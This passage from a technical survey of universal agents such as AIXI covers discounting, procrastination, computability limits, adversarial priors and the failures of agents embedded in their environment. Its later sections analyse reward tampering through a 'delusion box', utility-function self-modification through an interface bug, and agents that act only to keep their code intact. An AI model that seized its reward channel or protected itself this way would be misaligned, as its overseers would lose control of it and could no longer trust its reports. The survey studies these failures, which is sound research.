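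These cases support part of the claim about horizons. Without discounting, an infinite lifetime can leave an agent with no best policy, or with no point at which it must act. However, an agent that discounts geometrically also has an infinite lifetime, and the declining weights it gives to later rewards are enough to make it stop waiting.

### How much inconsistency costs

Small inconsistencies do only limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm by the weights that the agent has at step 1. Their regret is the value of the best policy by those weights, minus the value of what the agent actually does as its weights change. To compare the weights used at steps k and k + 1, they add up the differences for all rewards still to come:

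Δ_k = |d(k, k+1) − d(k+1, k+1)| + |d(k, k+2) − d(k+1, k+2)| + …

Let t be a step from which, on average over what may have happened by then, the remaining rewards are worth at most ε by the first weights, whatever policy the agent follows. The regret is then at most

ε + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_{t−1}

If rounding errors change a geometric agent's weights slightly from one step to the next, all the differences are small and the agent loses little.

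The bound also applies to truncated planning, where an agent has consistent weights but can only compute N steps ahead. When it moves from step k to step k + 1, a single new reward comes into view, the one at step k + N, so Δ_k is the weight of that step. The regret by the agent's first, truncated weights is therefore at most the sum of the weights from step N + 1 to step 2N. (The sum that Lattimore and Hutter print starts one step earlier and ends two steps earlier, which doesn't fit their own formula for Δ_k.)

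For geometric weights, this sum is γ^N·(1 − γ^N) of the total weight. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 23% of the total if it looks 10 steps ahead, 4.5% if it looks 29 ahead, and 0.5% if it looks 50 ahead. Judging the agent by the full weights instead adds at most another γ^N to the loss, which is also about 0.5% for 50 steps.

For a moving horizon with equal weights, the bound is useless because each new reward enters the horizon with a weight of 1, so the differences add up to H, which is as much as the agent could earn in H steps. A longer horizon does not reduce the problem. In the waiting environment, an agent with γ = 0.9 that sees only the current step and the next one still collects after two steps, because it gives the next step a weight of only 0.9.

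Lattimore and Hutter also show that the bound can't be improved much. At each step in their example, the agent gives no weight to its current reward and full weight to most later ones. It could switch at any time to a path with a reward of nearly 1 at every step, but switching one step later always looks slightly better, so it keeps delaying until it has lost almost everything it wanted at the start.

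### Planning around later selves

An agent that knows its preferences will change can plan for the change. Lattimore and Hutter mention a recovering alcoholic who is short-sighted in the evenings and so pours the alcohol away in the morning. They generalise the idea by treating the agent's decision at each step as a separate player's move in a game. Each player controls one action and values the whole sequence of rewards by the weights of its own step.

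In one of their examples, the first player's weights for the first three rewards are 2, 1 and 2, and the second player's weights for the second and third rewards are 3 and 1. The first player can end the game with a reward of 4, or take 1 and let the second player choose. The second player can take 3, or take 1 followed by another 3. By the first player's weights, these options are worth

- 2·4 = 8 for ending the game at once,
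- 2·1 + 1·3 = 5 if the second player takes 3,
- 2·1 + 1·1 + 2·3 = 9 if the second player takes 1 and then 3.

An agent that assumes it will follow its own plan continues, hoping for 9. But the second player prefers getting 3 at once, which it values at 9, to getting 1 and then 3, which it values at 6, so the agent ends up with 5. An agent that foresees this ends the game immediately and gets 8.

Such a solution is called a subgame perfect equilibrium. It is a policy under which no player, in any situation, could gain by changing its own action while the others stick to the policy. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists for every discount matrix and environment that meet their conditions, including environments with infinitely many steps.

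There may be several equilibria, though. The waiting environment with a moving horizon of two steps has exactly two. In one, the agent collects at every odd-numbered step if it hasn't already done so, and in the other at every even-numbered step. At an odd step in the first equilibrium, the agent knows that it would not collect at the next step, and the step after that is beyond its horizon, so it collects now. At an even step, it knows that it will collect at the next step, so it waits for the larger reward. The agent gets 1/2 in the first equilibrium and 2/3 in the second. By the same reasoning, a horizon of ten steps has ten equilibria, with rewards from 1/2 to 10/11. All are better than waiting forever, but the agent still needs a reason to choose one.

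Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player could pick the best equilibrium because it moves first, but they consider the general choice of equilibrium an open problem and another reason to use consistent weights. They also show that some equilibria do not match the optimal policy for any single set of weights. In their proof, chance sends the agent into one of two games that differ only in the reward that tempts a later self. Both games offer the same good sequence of rewards, but the agent pursues it only in the game where its later self would not spoil it. An agent with fixed weights would prefer that sequence to the alternative in both games or in neither.

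*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) turns this remedy into a learning algorithm. The algorithm starts from the last step and works backwards, choosing each action by taking the later choices as settled. Lesmana and Pun prefer this to committing to the initial plan, because commitment may not be possible and the plan may look poor once chance has taken the agent somewhere unexpected. Since the algorithm needs a last step, they consider only problems with a fixed end date.

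Their main test case is an investor who wants high expected wealth at a fixed date but dislikes variance. The variance of final wealth is measured around what the investor currently expects, so as those expectations change, the best plan for the remaining period can change too. Plans can therefore be inconsistent even with a fixed, finite horizon and no discounting.

### Procrastination in simulations

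Lamont, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested several discount functions in simulation for their 2017 paper, *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*. Their agent knew its environment and had two actions. One gave an immediate reward of 4, and the other gave 1,000 on the sixth consecutive choice and nothing before that. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792, and always working towards the large one earned 33,000. The agent planned by random sampling, looking 10 steps ahead, or 7 with power discounting. The experimenters counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

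They tried geometric discounting with values of γ from 0.1 to 1. The agent took the small rewards when γ was 0.4 or less, collected the large ones when it was 0.6 or more, and alternated between the two at 0.5. It never took an inconsistent action. With γ = 1 and a planning depth of 10, the agent in effect had a moving horizon with equal weights, but it still collected the large rewards because this environment gives no bonus for starting later.

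Lamont and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting with κ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then work towards the large one. It never started working towards the large one, so all 200 of its actions were inconsistent, and it earned a total reward of 792. They describe this agent as "eternally procrastinating". They found no inconsistent actions at the other values of κ they tested.

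With power discounting and β = 1.01, the agent took only small rewards for about 100 steps, then a mix of small and large ones, and finally went only for large ones. It earned 15,412 in total. Its behaviour changed as it aged, but it took no inconsistent actions.

The kinds of behaviour match the theory, but the parameter values do not match the paper's formulas. By the hyperbolic formula, a larger κ should make the agent more short-sighted, yet the agent reportedly took small rewards when κ was below 1.8 and large ones when it was above. An exact planner using the formula would go for the large reward at every value tested, and would begin to procrastinate only when κ was above about 8. With power discounting, the large reward should be attractive from the first step, when it is worth about 164 and six small rewards together are worth less than 10. Either the approximate planner or a difference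 between the formulas and the code could explain these mismatches. The experiment therefore shows that procrastination can occur, but gives little information about the parameter values at which it begins.

### Removing the inconsistency from a learning agent

More recent work tests whether consistency helps agents that have to learn. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* describes an agent that approximates hyperbolic discounting with standard learning methods. A hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of many geometric ones, so the agent can learn values for several discount rates and combine them. However, it restarts its discounting from the present at every step. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, object that the resulting policy need not be optimal for any single objective.

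Their agent uses the same hyperbolic curve but counts time from the start of the episode. With weights 1/(1 + t), the reward at the second step always counts half as much as the reward at the first. The agent has to keep track of the time because the best action in a given situation may depend on it.

Moghimi and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 Atari video games, training each agent on 40 million frames and repeating each run three times. The consistent agent did better in 39 games. Its improvement over the inconsistent agent averaged about 40%, with a median of 18%. To check whether the gain came only from knowing the time, they also gave the time to an inconsistent agent, and the consistent agent kept a considerable advantage. They used a fifth of the usual amount of training and did not aim for record scores, so the result shows only how the two methods compare.

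This repair makes the horizon longer as the agent ages. When the agent counts time from the present, delaying a reward from the current step to the next always halves its weight. When it counts from the start of the episode, the same delay halves the weight at first, but only multiplies it by 10/11 at the tenth step, and the reduction keeps shrinking after that. The agent becomes consistent by becoming more patient with age, as in power discounting.

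The growing horizon does cause a technical problem. Standard methods for endless tasks work because each step shrinks the remaining error by a factor that stays under a fixed limit less than 1. With hyperbolic weights, this factor approaches 1. Moghimi and colleagues solve the problem by capping the factor. With a cap of 0.99, the weights 1/(1 + t) keep their hyperbolic shape for about the first 98 steps and are geometric from then on, so the effective horizon stops growing. The agent is consistent with or without the cap, because either way it uses a single set of weights for its whole life.

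## Would the failures remain if the agent were computable?

The procrastinating agent in the simulations ran on an ordinary computer, so time-inconsistency does not depend on incomputability. Traps and poor exploration would also remain if the agent were computable, although AIXI and most of the agents with learning guarantees are incomputable. Making an agent computable also adds a new failure.

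### One decision without information

The smallest case is the choice between heaven and hell, where α leads to hell in world 1 and to heaven in world 2, and β does the opposite. Since the agent chooses before it has observed anything, the only thing that matters about its policy is the probability p that it takes α. Its value is

1 − p in world 1, and p in world 2

The agent's expected values in the two worlds add up to 1, so the smaller is at most 1/2. The best policy for either world has value 1, so in at least one world the agent loses at least half of the attainable value in expectation. A policy that tosses a fair coin loses exactly half in both worlds, and any deterministic policy loses all of it in one.

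The discount function and the lifetime don't change this share, because all the rewards after the choice are equal.

A deterministic policy for this decision is a lookup table with a single entry. More computing power wouldn't improve it. Even a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program ever stops, wouldn't reveal which world the agent is in.

Leike and Hutter apply the example to AIXI itself. Whatever AIXI's first action is, there is a world in which that action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven. This world is computable although AIXI is not, because its program only has to specify one action. If an intelligence test gives this world 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

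### Computable agents with the same failures

With a fixed lifetime, a computable agent can copy AIXI exactly. In their paper on computability, Leike and Hutter point out that a lifetime of m steps allows only finitely many different policies, so a finite table can hold the optimal one. With two actions, two percepts and a lifetime of 10 steps, the table needs 349,525 entries, one for each history of fewer than 10 steps. No general method can find the right table for every m, but for each m some program contains it. That program enters the same traps as AIXI and gives up the same experiments.

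With discounting, a computable copy of AIXI can do nearly as well as AIXI itself. For γ = 0.9, an agent that copies AIXI's first 29 steps and then repeats one action forever has a value within 0.05 of AIXI's in every environment.

Much simpler computable agents fail too. The Bayes-optimal agent that took the 3% gamble and the one that stopped testing a better action after step 100 both made decisions that can be computed in a few lines of arithmetic.

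A computable agent can also explore until it destroys itself. Suppose the lever again carries a 1% risk per pull, but the agent considers it possible that the nth pull leads to heaven instead, for any n, or that no pull does. With geometric discounting, a program that pulls the lever at step t with probability 1/t until it finds heaven is strongly optimal in all these environments. If there is no heaven, then with probability 1 it keeps pulling until it is destroyed.

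### An environment that computes its agent

Requiring the agent to be computable adds another failure. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for every discount function, no computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

Let π be such a policy. The environment that defeats it gives the reward

r_t = 0 if a_t = π(history), and r_t = 1 otherwise

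At each step, the environment's program runs the program for π on the history so far and compares the result with the agent's action. The environment is therefore computable and belongs to the class. The agent earns 0 at every step, while a policy that always takes a different action earns 1. The gap Δ_t is 1 at every step, so its average is 1, the largest possible value.

For example, suppose an agent records the average reward of each of two actions, takes the one with the higher average, and tries the other at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the environment built from its own program, both averages are still 0 after a million steps, although at each step the action it didn't take would have given a reward of 1. The experiments also earn 0, because they are part of the program too.

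The proof does not use the length of the horizon, so an agent that cares almost entirely about its next reward loses as much as one that looks a million steps ahead. The impossibility result for growing horizons also applies to incomputable agents, but not to agents with short horizons.

AIXI escapes this construction only because it is incomputable. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, there would be a computable environment that gave reward 0 as long as the agent acted like AIXI and reward 1 forever once it departed. AIXI's prior would assign that environment a positive weight w. AIXI would gradually learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy, while departing would be worth at least w. It would therefore depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction. Leike and Hutter use this argument to prove that AIXI is incomputable for every universal Turing machine,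 whether its lifetime is finite or infinite.

Over any fixed lifetime, however, being incomputable does not protect an agent. To defeat a deterministic agent for m steps, an environment needs only a list of the m actions that the agent takes while it receives no reward. A program can contain any finite list, even if no program could have worked it out. Every deterministic agent therefore has a computable environment in which it earns 0 when it could have earned m. With two possible actions, the list takes at most m bits, so AIXI's prior may give this environment a weight of only about 2^(−m), which is too little for AIXI to identify it in time.

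### Random choices and smaller classes

Lattimore and Hutter discuss several ways around their theorem. The first is to let the agent act at random, since the proof covers only deterministic policies. They write that this would be a good solution if true random noise exists, but they doubt that a computable random policy can be weakly optimal.

A small change to their environment supports that doubt. Suppose a program can calculate the probability of each of the agent's two actions, and the environment gives a reward of 1 only for the less likely one. The agent then has at most a 1/2 chance of a reward at each step, while a policy that always takes the less likely action earns 1 every time. Choosing at random can therefore halve the agent's expected loss, from 1 to 1/2 per step, but can't reduce it further. (If the program can only approximate the probabilities, the minimum loss is slightly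 below 1/2.)

A second option is to ask for a guarantee over fewer environments. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent needs a list of the environments it might face. No program can list exactly the computable ones, because a candidate program may run forever without returning a percept, and no general test can detect this.

A program can list the environments in some smaller classes. Lattimore and Hutter's example is the class of deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards. For this class, their agent needs only a computer and a source of random numbers. The environment that defeats the agent lies outside this class because it has to simulate an agent whose history keeps growing.

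They also question how much the theorem matters in practice. It provides one bad environment for each policy, about as complex as the policy itself, and the world does not generally seem to be adversarial in this way. They mention one exception, an environment that is itself a learning agent, which could lead to an arms race in complexity. They add that people usually care about behaviour within a finite time.

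### How incomputable AIXI is

Some incomputable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how often a precise statement of the problem has to alternate between "there is" and "for every". Saying that a program stops takes one such phrase ("there is a step at which it stops"), while saying that it stops on every input takes two ("for every input, there is a step at which it stops").

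Four levels matter for AIXI:

- At level 1, a program gives the right answer and stops.
- At level 2, a program gives provisional answers and revises them finitely often, but nobody can tell from its output when it has finished revising. Problems at this level are called limit computable.
- At level 3, the program can do this only with the help of a halting oracle.
- At level 4, it needs a stronger oracle, which can also answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle.

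The table shows the levels that Leike and Hutter prove sufficient.

| Agent | Optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition, fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, original definition, infinite horizon | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI, repaired definition, either horizon | 3 | 2 |
| Agent that knows its computable environment, either horizon | 2 | 1 |

Exact optimality is one level harder to compute than approximate optimality because of ties. If the estimated values of two actions agree to a thousand decimal places, they may be equal or differ at the next place. An agent that accepts a loss of up to ε can take either action without finding out. Leike and Hutter note that ε can shrink towards zero as the agent ages, so the agent loses little by accepting this.

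The last row shows how discounting helps. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an agent that knows its environment can stop planning after 29 steps, because later rewards contribute less than 0.05. With two actions and two percepts, it still has to check a large but finite number of possible futures, about 3 × 10^17.

In the original definition of AIXI, an infinite horizon adds one level. The prior includes environments that may end, meaning they may stop producing percepts. The original formula adds up the rewards over m steps, multiplies the total by the probability that all m percepts arrive, and then lets m go to infinity, so it counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Confirming that a future never ends requires checking every later step, which adds another "for every" to the problem.

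This definition also produces bad decisions. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then the environment continues forever without rewards. The original agent chooses the second action.

Leike and Hutter repair the definition by weighting each reward by the probability of receiving it, whether or not the environment continues afterwards. Since rewards are never negative, extending the calculation to later steps can only raise the total. An infinite horizon then needs no higher level than a fixed lifetime, because the extra level came from the way the original formula handled infinity.

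Leike and Hutter prove that exact AIXI is not limit computable under the original definition, using a specially chosen universal machine. Under the repaired definition, they prove that the optimal agent in one specially built environment is not limit computable.

Level 2 is enough for a learning guarantee. Leike's thesis describes an agent based on BayesExp that is weakly optimal and limit computable. An environment can't defeat this agent by running its program, because the environment has to give a reward at every step and can't wait for the program's final answer. An agent that has to act by a deadline can use its provisional answer at that moment, but this makes the agent computable, and Lattimore and Hutter's theorem then applies to it.

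### A prior that enforces obedience

The choice of universal machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however bad. For any computable policy π, there is a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow π. One such prior made AIXI predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly.

Leike's construction gives each environment a twin that behaves like the original as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The prior puts weight 1 − ε on the twins and ε on the originals. The originals and the twins produce the same percepts while the agent follows π, so no evidence shifts weight from one group to the other. Departing is therefore worth at most ε, and AIXI follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

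Suppose ε = 0.01 and π always pulls the arm of a slot machine that pays 0.1, although another arm pays 1. Once AIXI knows what its arm pays, it assigns a value of 0.1 to staying and at most 0.01 to switching, so it never switches. This doesn't depend on AIXI being incomputable. An agent with just two hypotheses, a 99% chance that switching leads to hell and a 1% chance that it pays 1 forever, makes the same comparison and also stays.

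A horizon of one step doesn't help here, because the punishment begins with the first reward after the departure. It helped in the prediction task because π was wrong about two bits in every three. Before a bit that π will get wrong, a one-step agent expects no reward from obeying, so it departs and discovers that there is no hell. An agent with γ = 0.9 also counts the rewards that come after the wrong predictions, so even just before two of them it values π at about 0.30 and obeys. A short horizon therefore lets AIXI escape a policy only if the policy has bad stretches at least roughly as long as the horizon.

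### Why a finite lifetime makes the prior matter more

With an infinite lifetime, the dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's value arbitrarily close to that of any computable policy π in every environment. AIXI may still stop following π at some late step if it comes to expect too little value from it. For finite lifetimes, Leike and Hutter prove the stronger result that for any deterministic policy, computable or not, some universal prior makes that policy's action the only optimal one at every step of AIXI's lifetime.

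The proof relies on the agent's finite lifetime. Only finitely many histories can occur, so there is a smallest value that AIXI ever expects from the policy, and the designer of the prior can set ε below it. The policy also fits in a table, so it is computable over that lifetime even if it would not be computable over an infinite one.

The indifference prior goes further and makes every policy optimal. It requires a fixed lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The universal machine treats the first m bits of every program as a key. If bit t of the key is 1, the machine flips the agent's action at step t before passing it to the rest of the program.

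AIXI's prior is equivalent to feeding the machine random bits, so each bit of the key is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Whatever the agent does, the rest of the program receives m random actions, so every policy has the same expected reward. AIXI's behaviour then depends only on how it breaks ties. Working out the earlier bits of the key doesn't help, because they carry no information about the later ones. For m = 1, the agent is in the same position as in the two-world example with even odds.

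Leike and Hutter call this choice of machine unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than m bits and the machine has to be designed for a particular m. If the designer extends AIXI's life and keeps the same machine, the key runs out and the agent's actions begin to matter. They compare this with a problem in prediction. Solomonoff's method makes at most about K(x) errors on a computable sequence x, but this bound is uninformative for the first m predictions if every program is longer than m bits. An agent with a short life may not gather enough evidence to overcome its prior.

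### A computable version that cannot act

Hutter designed AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. It considers programs of at most l bits, each of which outputs an action and a claimed lower bound on its expected value. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs proven never to overstate this value. At each step, it then runs each of these programs for at most t computing steps and takes the action with the highest bound. It aims to do at least as well as any agent within these limits whose bounds can be proven valid by a short enough proof.

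Leike's Gödel prior leaves AIXItl without any programs to run. The prior uses a universal machine that also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers, and checks k steps of the search at step k. If the search succeeded, the machine would output a value of 2, above the maximum possible value of 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one.

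But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the value of 2 will never appear. It therefore can't verify any program's claims. Whatever the values of t and l and the limit on proof length, AIXItl finds no acceptable program and takes no action.

An unlimited future does matter in this case. For any fixed k, Peano arithmetic can prove by calculation that the special machine and the ordinary one agree at step k. It fails only to prove that they agree for every k. If AIXItl had a fixed lifetime and only had to verify claims up to its last step, sufficiently long proofs could rule out the value of 2. A bounded effective horizon would not be enough, because an agent with geometric discounting still makes claims about infinitely many steps.

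Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated. Limiting the computing time of the ε-optimal version gives a computable agent that, unlike AIXItl, converges to AIXI as the time limit rises. AIXItl is also vulnerable to the other two priors, and its formal system can fail too.

| Prior | Effect | Requires a fixed lifetime? | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | AIXI follows a chosen policy while it expects more than ε from it | No | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
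| Indifference | Every policy is optimal for AIXI | Yes, of m steps | m |
| Gödel | AIXItl accepts no program | No | 0 |

The last column shows how many bits must be added to an ordinary program to run it on the special machine. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, this is only 7 bits. Changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors in prediction, but AIXI has no such guarantee, because a single early action can decide all later rewards.

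Leike regards all three machines as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the ranking he was looking for does not exist. One could instead require short translations to and from a trusted reference machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

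## Would the failures remain if the agent were part of its environment?

AIXItl is computable, but like AIXI, it is defined as if the computer it runs on were not part of the world it acts on. Critics say this dualism could lead a universal agent to harm or deceive itself in several ways. Placing the agent inside its environment corrects some of these mistakes, mainly those about what the agent itself will do. But it doesn't make exploration safe, and it gives the agent a finite life of unknown length, which can lengthen the effective horizon.

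### What dualism leaves out

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player. None of AIXI's hypotheses describes where its actions come from. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), dualistic agents also have to be larger than their environments and tend not to model reasoning about themselves.

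AIXI can therefore consider a world in which its rewards stop or its actions no longer have any effect, but not one in which damage to its hardware changes how it chooses. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that neither AIXI nor AIXItl can predict, even in principle, that people will update its code.

Orseau and Ring let the environment store the agent's program, alter it and, in their most radical version, compute it. The value of an initial program is still a weighted sum of future utilities, with weights that add up to 1. A designer can therefore give a fully embedded agent a short or long horizon, so the two suspected causes can be judged separately.

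Embedding also makes one earlier failure worse. If the environment can read the agent's code, then for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1. Acting at random no longer halves the loss, because the environment can identify the agent from its code without predicting its actions. This holds for any discount function.

### The anvil problem

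Suppose a robot running AIXI finds an anvil hanging above its computer. Dropping the anvil might be informative, and none of AIXI's hypotheses identifies the computer as the source of the robot's choices.

AIXI can still represent part of the danger, because its prior includes the hypothesis that the reward is 0 forever once the anvil falls. This is an ordinary trap, but AIXI may have no evidence for it before the anvil falls.

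In an online discussion of the problem, a defender of AIXI argued that engineers could supply the evidence through pain, by connecting sensors that lower the reward whenever something threatens the robot's body. AIXI would receive this signal long before it had a good model of its body, and would learn to avoid whatever causes it. Another participant observed that people who cannot feel pain injure themselves badly, sometimes fatally, so humans have not solved the problem by reasoning alone.

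Pain deters the agent only if the agent gives enough weight to rewards at the time the pain arrives. Suppose a knock raises the reward by 0.1 now and lowers it by 0.5 one step later. The agent avoids the knock if 0.5γ is greater than 0.1, which means γ must be above 0.2. An agent with a horizon of one step keeps knocking itself, however well it has learned that pain follows. If the pain comes later, an agent with γ = 0.9 is no longer deterred once the delay reaches 16 steps, and one with γ = 0.99 once it reaches 161. Shortening the horizon therefore makes this form of the anvil problem worse.

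Damage that alters the agent's decisions is harder for AIXI to handle. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly, because it treats its future actions as its own choices and never predicts that they will go wrong. Since it expects no loss from the radiation, a different discount rate would not change its behavior, so the fault here lies with dualism.

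Wyeth and Hutter proposed a fix called hardened AIXI. At every step, it recalculates the actions it would have chosen so far and treats any interference with them as an effect of the environment. If engineers first tampered with its hardware in harmless ways, it could learn that physical events disrupt its actions and infer that an anvil might disrupt them permanently.

### The delusion box

An agent in the real world may also gain control of its own sensors. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* represents this with a delusion box, a device between the environment and the agent that changes percepts as the agent instructs. A reinforcement-learning agent can set the box to report a reward of 1 at every step.

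Let p be the probability, by the agent's beliefs, that it has such a box, and let r̄ be its expected reward if it has one and doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most

p·r̄ + (1 − p)

because without a box the reward could be at most 1. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For r̄ = 1/2, this threshold is 2/3.

Ring and Orseau give the agent a moving horizon of m steps, but m doesn't appear in the threshold. The box changes the reward in the same step that the agent programs the box, so even an agent that maximizes only its next reward will use it.

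The horizon matters when the agent has to travel to the box. If the agent normally earns 1/2 per step and earns nothing during the n steps to the box, the trip is worth γ^n, compared with 1/2 for staying. An agent with γ = 0.9 will therefore travel up to 6 steps, and one with γ = 0.99 up to 68. A short horizon keeps the agent away from distant boxes but doesn't make it value the real environment.

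The agent's goal matters more. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for reaching a goal would also use the box, because it can supply the right observations, and that an agent rewarded for correct predictions would use it because it can supply very predictable ones. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible within the next m steps, so it avoids constant use of the box, which would block the information it needs. All these agents have bounded horizons.

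The delusion box doesn't depend on embedding either. A dualistic agent treats an environment with a box like any other environment in which some actions produce high rewards. Embedding adds a risk to using the box, because the environment can rewrite the agent while the agent receives false rewards.

Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the only alternative to the agent's program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives a reward of 0. The optimal agent then gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves as if its only aim were to survive. With a longer horizon, it has more future reward to protect.

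An embedded survival agent, whose code is part of the environment, still explores too little in some environments, even though it looks only m steps ahead. In Ring and Orseau's example, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0. They adapt Orseau's proof about AIXI to show that the agent eventually stops taking this action for good, so it misses any later change in the action's effects.

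### Changing one's own program

An embedded agent may be able to rewrite itself. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that is offered an extremely high reward for giving up every action except a default one. A utility maximiser accepts if the offer really is better than every alternative, but an agent that accepts by mistake cannot act to recover. An offer that gives a reward of 1 for k steps and then 0 forever is the trap described earlier for short-sighted agents, and a longer horizon helps for the same reason.

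The agent might also change its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function, the rule that scores what happens, with one that always returns 1.

Suppose the agent otherwise expects a utility of 1/2 at every step, and the new rule takes effect one step after the command. If the agent judges the future by whatever rule it will then have, changing the rule is worth

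(1 − γ)/2 + γ = (1 + γ)/2

This is more than 1/2 for every γ above 0. It is 0.505 for γ = 0.01 and 0.995 for γ = 0.99. A longer horizon therefore increases the temptation, but only a one-step horizon (γ = 0) removes it. If the agent instead judges the future by its present rule, it leaves the rule alone, because it predicts that its successor would otherwise stop trying to win at chess.

An agent can also change itself without understanding the consequences, like a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. If the agent assumes its program will stay the same, it predicts the same behaviour from itself whether or not it makes the change. It therefore ignores the harm to its later decisions, whatever its discount rate. AIXI has this problem because it assumes it will continue to act as AIXI.

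Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and evaluates them by its current utility function. They assume geometric discounting, but the discount factor γ appears in neither condition.

### What happens when AIXI predicts its own actions?

One direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this variant joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both. Researchers usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but had not proved it.

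Joint AIXI is incomputable, so its actions come from a process outside its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Their example is an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, where the reward equals the action just taken. They prove that for some incomputable sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of true rewards goes to zero. For ordinary AIXI, this probability stays above a positive constant.

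The failure has a technical remedy. Solomonoff's mixture assigns some probability to the sequence ending, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. If joint AIXI rescales them to add up to 1, its predictions become accurate in every deterministic environment it considers, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to random environments is an open question, though Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

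They also don't know whether joint AIXI fails when it chooses its own actions, since it may never choose a sequence that misleads it. They don't prove that it would drop an anvil on itself or rewrite itself badly, either. Their theorems are about predicting percepts, so no result depends on the discount function. They define value over a finite lifetime and say that the difference from an infinite horizon doesn't matter for their purposes.

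Other designs avoid the mismatch between the agent and its hypotheses. One uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that lets agents predict other agents with access to it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead proposes a universal predictor that can reason consistently about worlds containing agents that use it. These agents discount geometrically, so their effective horizon is bounded.

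Universal agents that predict their own actions behave differently in games against copies of themselves. Suppose two identical agents each receive 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 1 and the other receives 0. A dualistic agent treats its copy's choice as independent of its own. Defecting then earns it 1/4 more whatever the copy does, so both agents defect and receive 1/4. A self-predicting agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, so it cooperates and receives 3/4. The game lasts one step, so the horizon cannot explain the difference.

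Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI values an action by all the discounted rewards it expects to follow, but it chooses only the current action and predicts its later ones. It can therefore learn that it misbehaves in the radioactive room. But it may also distrust itself without good reason. In an example that Wyeth credits to a commentator called Diffractor, an agent that swims well wants to reach another island but isn't sure that it will choose to swim once it is in the water.

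Suppose staying gives a reward of 1/2 per step forever. Jumping gives no reward for one step, after which the agent either reaches the island and receives 1 per step forever or drowns and receives 0. If the agent expects to swim with probability p, jumping is worth γp, compared with 1/2 for staying. It therefore jumps if p is above 0.556 for γ = 0.9, or above 0.505 for γ = 0.99. An agent with p = 0.4 stays at every discount rate and never learns that it would have swum. An ordinary planner with either value of γ would jump, because it assumes it will make the right choice in the water.

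Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but now marks the theorem as broken. Part of it relied on geometric discounting to keep the effective horizon from changing as the agent ages.

### Death inside the theory

Unlike an agent outside the world, an embedded agent can die. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a way to represent death without changing AIXI's definition. If the agent takes action a after history h, environment ν implies a probability of death of

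1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

where the sum covers all possible percepts e. If there are two percepts and each has probability 0.45, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that no percept ever comes again. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent maximising expected value treats this exactly like entering a state with a reward of 0 forever.

The range of the rewards then matters. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death whenever an alternative has positive value. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, life is worth less than 0 and the agent chooses death. Subtracting a constant from all rewards normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here the reward for being dead stays at 0.

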